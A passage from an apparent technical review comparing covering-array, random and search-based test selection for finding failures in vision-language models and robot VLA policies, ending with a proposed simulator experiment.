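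Part of the arrays' lead over random tests may come from stronger changes rather than from coverage. Weak text changes often leave a short question unchanged, so the joint test repeats an image-only test. Wan and Wang skip these repeats and use the strongest remaining changes instead. For the questions in this comparison, roughly 45% of the joint tests were repeats or had inconsistent grades, so perhaps ten of the 25 tests in a typical "array" list were chosen for their strength.

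The number of failures per question helps explain why pairwise arrays missed so many. If a pair of values always caused failure, at least 16 of the 400 joint tests would fail, because the two remaining factors have at least 4 × 4 combinations. But a vulnerable question failed only about seven joint tests on average. The totals imply that at least 59% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 64% for Qwen3-VL failed fewer than 16 tests, so they cannot have had a two-factor trigger. Unchanged questions lower these counts somewhat. Still, many failures apparently depended on a particular strength of a particular change, which takes three or four factors to specify in this model. Treating each altered image and each altered question as a single value would turn these into two-factor failures, but the pairwise array would then need all 400 tests.

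The best method in the table used other models' results to decide which combinations to try first. Collecting those results took 327,000 to 420,000 queries. If each query were a 20-second rollout, this would take one simulator 76 to 97 days, or a hundred simulators about a day. A laboratory that keeps full results for its earlier policies would already have this data.

When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again. In a matching set of tests that had passed, fewer than 1% failed when rerun. Policies that choose their actions partly at random may be less consistent.

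Results from a model that answers questions are only partial evidence about a model that controls a robot. The first gives one answer to one image, whereas a VLA policy receives new images after every movement and can recover from a mistake or make it worse. The library also contains no shifted cameras, moved objects or unusual arm poses, and changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose were among those that hurt policies most in LIBERO-Plus. Since VLA policies start out as vision-language models, some sensitivity to blurred images and misspelled instructions may carry over, but the test methods may rank differently on robot policies.

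### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (October 2026), Qin, Cui and colleagues examined how well a test list's coverage predicts the number of faults it finds. They used eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, which together had 715 faults that researchers had inserted and 197 real ones. They made 32 test scenarios by leaving out some of each program's settings. Each list had 2 to 50 tests, chosen either at random or by "adaptive random" selection, which makes each new test as different as possible from the earlier ones.

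Of the measures compared, combination coverage was the best predictor, and it worked best at strength three. Pair coverage quickly gets close to 100%, after which it can't be used to separate good lists from better ones, while at strengths above three even good lists cover only a small share of the combinations. Someone testing a robot policy could likewise choose between two pairwise arrays by comparing how many triples each covers.

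The average R² was 0.59, meaning that differences in coverage accounted for 59% of the variation in faults found. R² ranged from 0 to 0.95 across scenarios. The scenario with an R² of 0 was too small to be informative, but a scenario for the compression program gzip had an R² of only 0.04 with random lists. Coverage therefore predicts the number of faults found well in some programs and very poorly in others.

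Even the average probably overstates the effect of coverage. Each correlation combines short and long lists, and a longer list tends to have more coverage and find more faults because it contains more tests. In the three programs with real faults, the study also defines each fault by the value combinations that trigger it, so covering the right combination is the same as finding the fault. None of the lists came from a covering-array generator, so the study doesn't show whether an array would beat a random list of the same length.

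DeepCT, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2019, applies combination coverage to the activations of neurons in a network instead of to conditions in the scene. A layer of 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off has nearly two million pairs of neuron states. A tester can't set these states directly and has to find inputs that produce them. According to Wan and Wang, later work by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage does not necessarily find more defects. Wan and Wang therefore judge a list of tests by the failures it exposes.

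### The missing comparison on robots

No published study seems to have run a covering array, random tests and the full set of combinations on the same robot policy. Some studies make part of the comparison.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, compared random tests, adaptive random tests and a search for failures on four VLA policies in simulation. The task was to pick up one of seven objects, and the tests varied the object, its position and its orientation. After some initial tests, the search trains a model to predict which scenes will fail. One version then scores each candidate scene as

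α × (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from earlier tests),

and α rises during testing, to at most 0.85, so the search gradually moves from exploring to aiming for failures. With this approach, the measured success rate of GR00T N1.6 dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%.

The search deliberately picks scenes where the policy fails, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the policy is worse than it seemed. A randomly relabelled covering array has the same average failure rate as random tests. A search can find many more failures than either, but it may find the same weakness repeatedly, so Kanwal and colleagues also measure how varied the failures are.

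A method that finds more failures can also cover fewer conditions. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests software for robots whose tool has to pivot around a fixed point. The search method that found failures at the highest rate covered fewer cells of the reference grid than another search method did.

Liao and colleagues came closest to the full comparison. They didn't try a covering array, but their real-robot data could provide a first answer without new rollouts. If the row and column of the object's position count as separate factors with 11 values each, a pairwise array for all four factors needs 121 tests. Researchers could look up the scores for those 121 conditions, replacing any that the robot couldn't run, and compare them with the scores for many random sets of 121. With only four factors, though, this comparison would provide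 little evidence about failures that require several changes.

A better experiment would use a simulator and six factors with four values each, such as lighting, camera pose, table texture, distractors, object pose and arm starting pose. This gives 4⁶ = 4,096 scenes per task. Running them all for ten tasks takes 40,960 rollouts, which is nine and a half days on one simulator or just over two hours on a hundred. Testers could then use the saved results to evaluate thousands of different test lists without running more rollouts.

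The shortest pairwise array for these factors has 19 tests, and 19 random tests cover 71% of pairs. If nearly all failures have two-factor triggers, the arrays should find nearly all of those triggers and the random lists should find about 71%. If the arrays and random lists do equally well, either the failures are so common that any list finds them, or they need more than two factors to trigger them. Testers could tell which by looking up the smallest trigger for each failure in the full results. They could then repeat the comparison with three-way arrays, which need at least 64 tests.

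The comparison should also include a search like that of Kanwal and colleagues and a list that starts with the largest changes, a simple rule that beat the arrays in M³-Test. For each list that a policy passes, the testers should count how many of the remaining scenes it fails. They should also rerun a sample of passes and failures with new random seeds, so that they don't mistake chance failures for failures caused by rare combinations.
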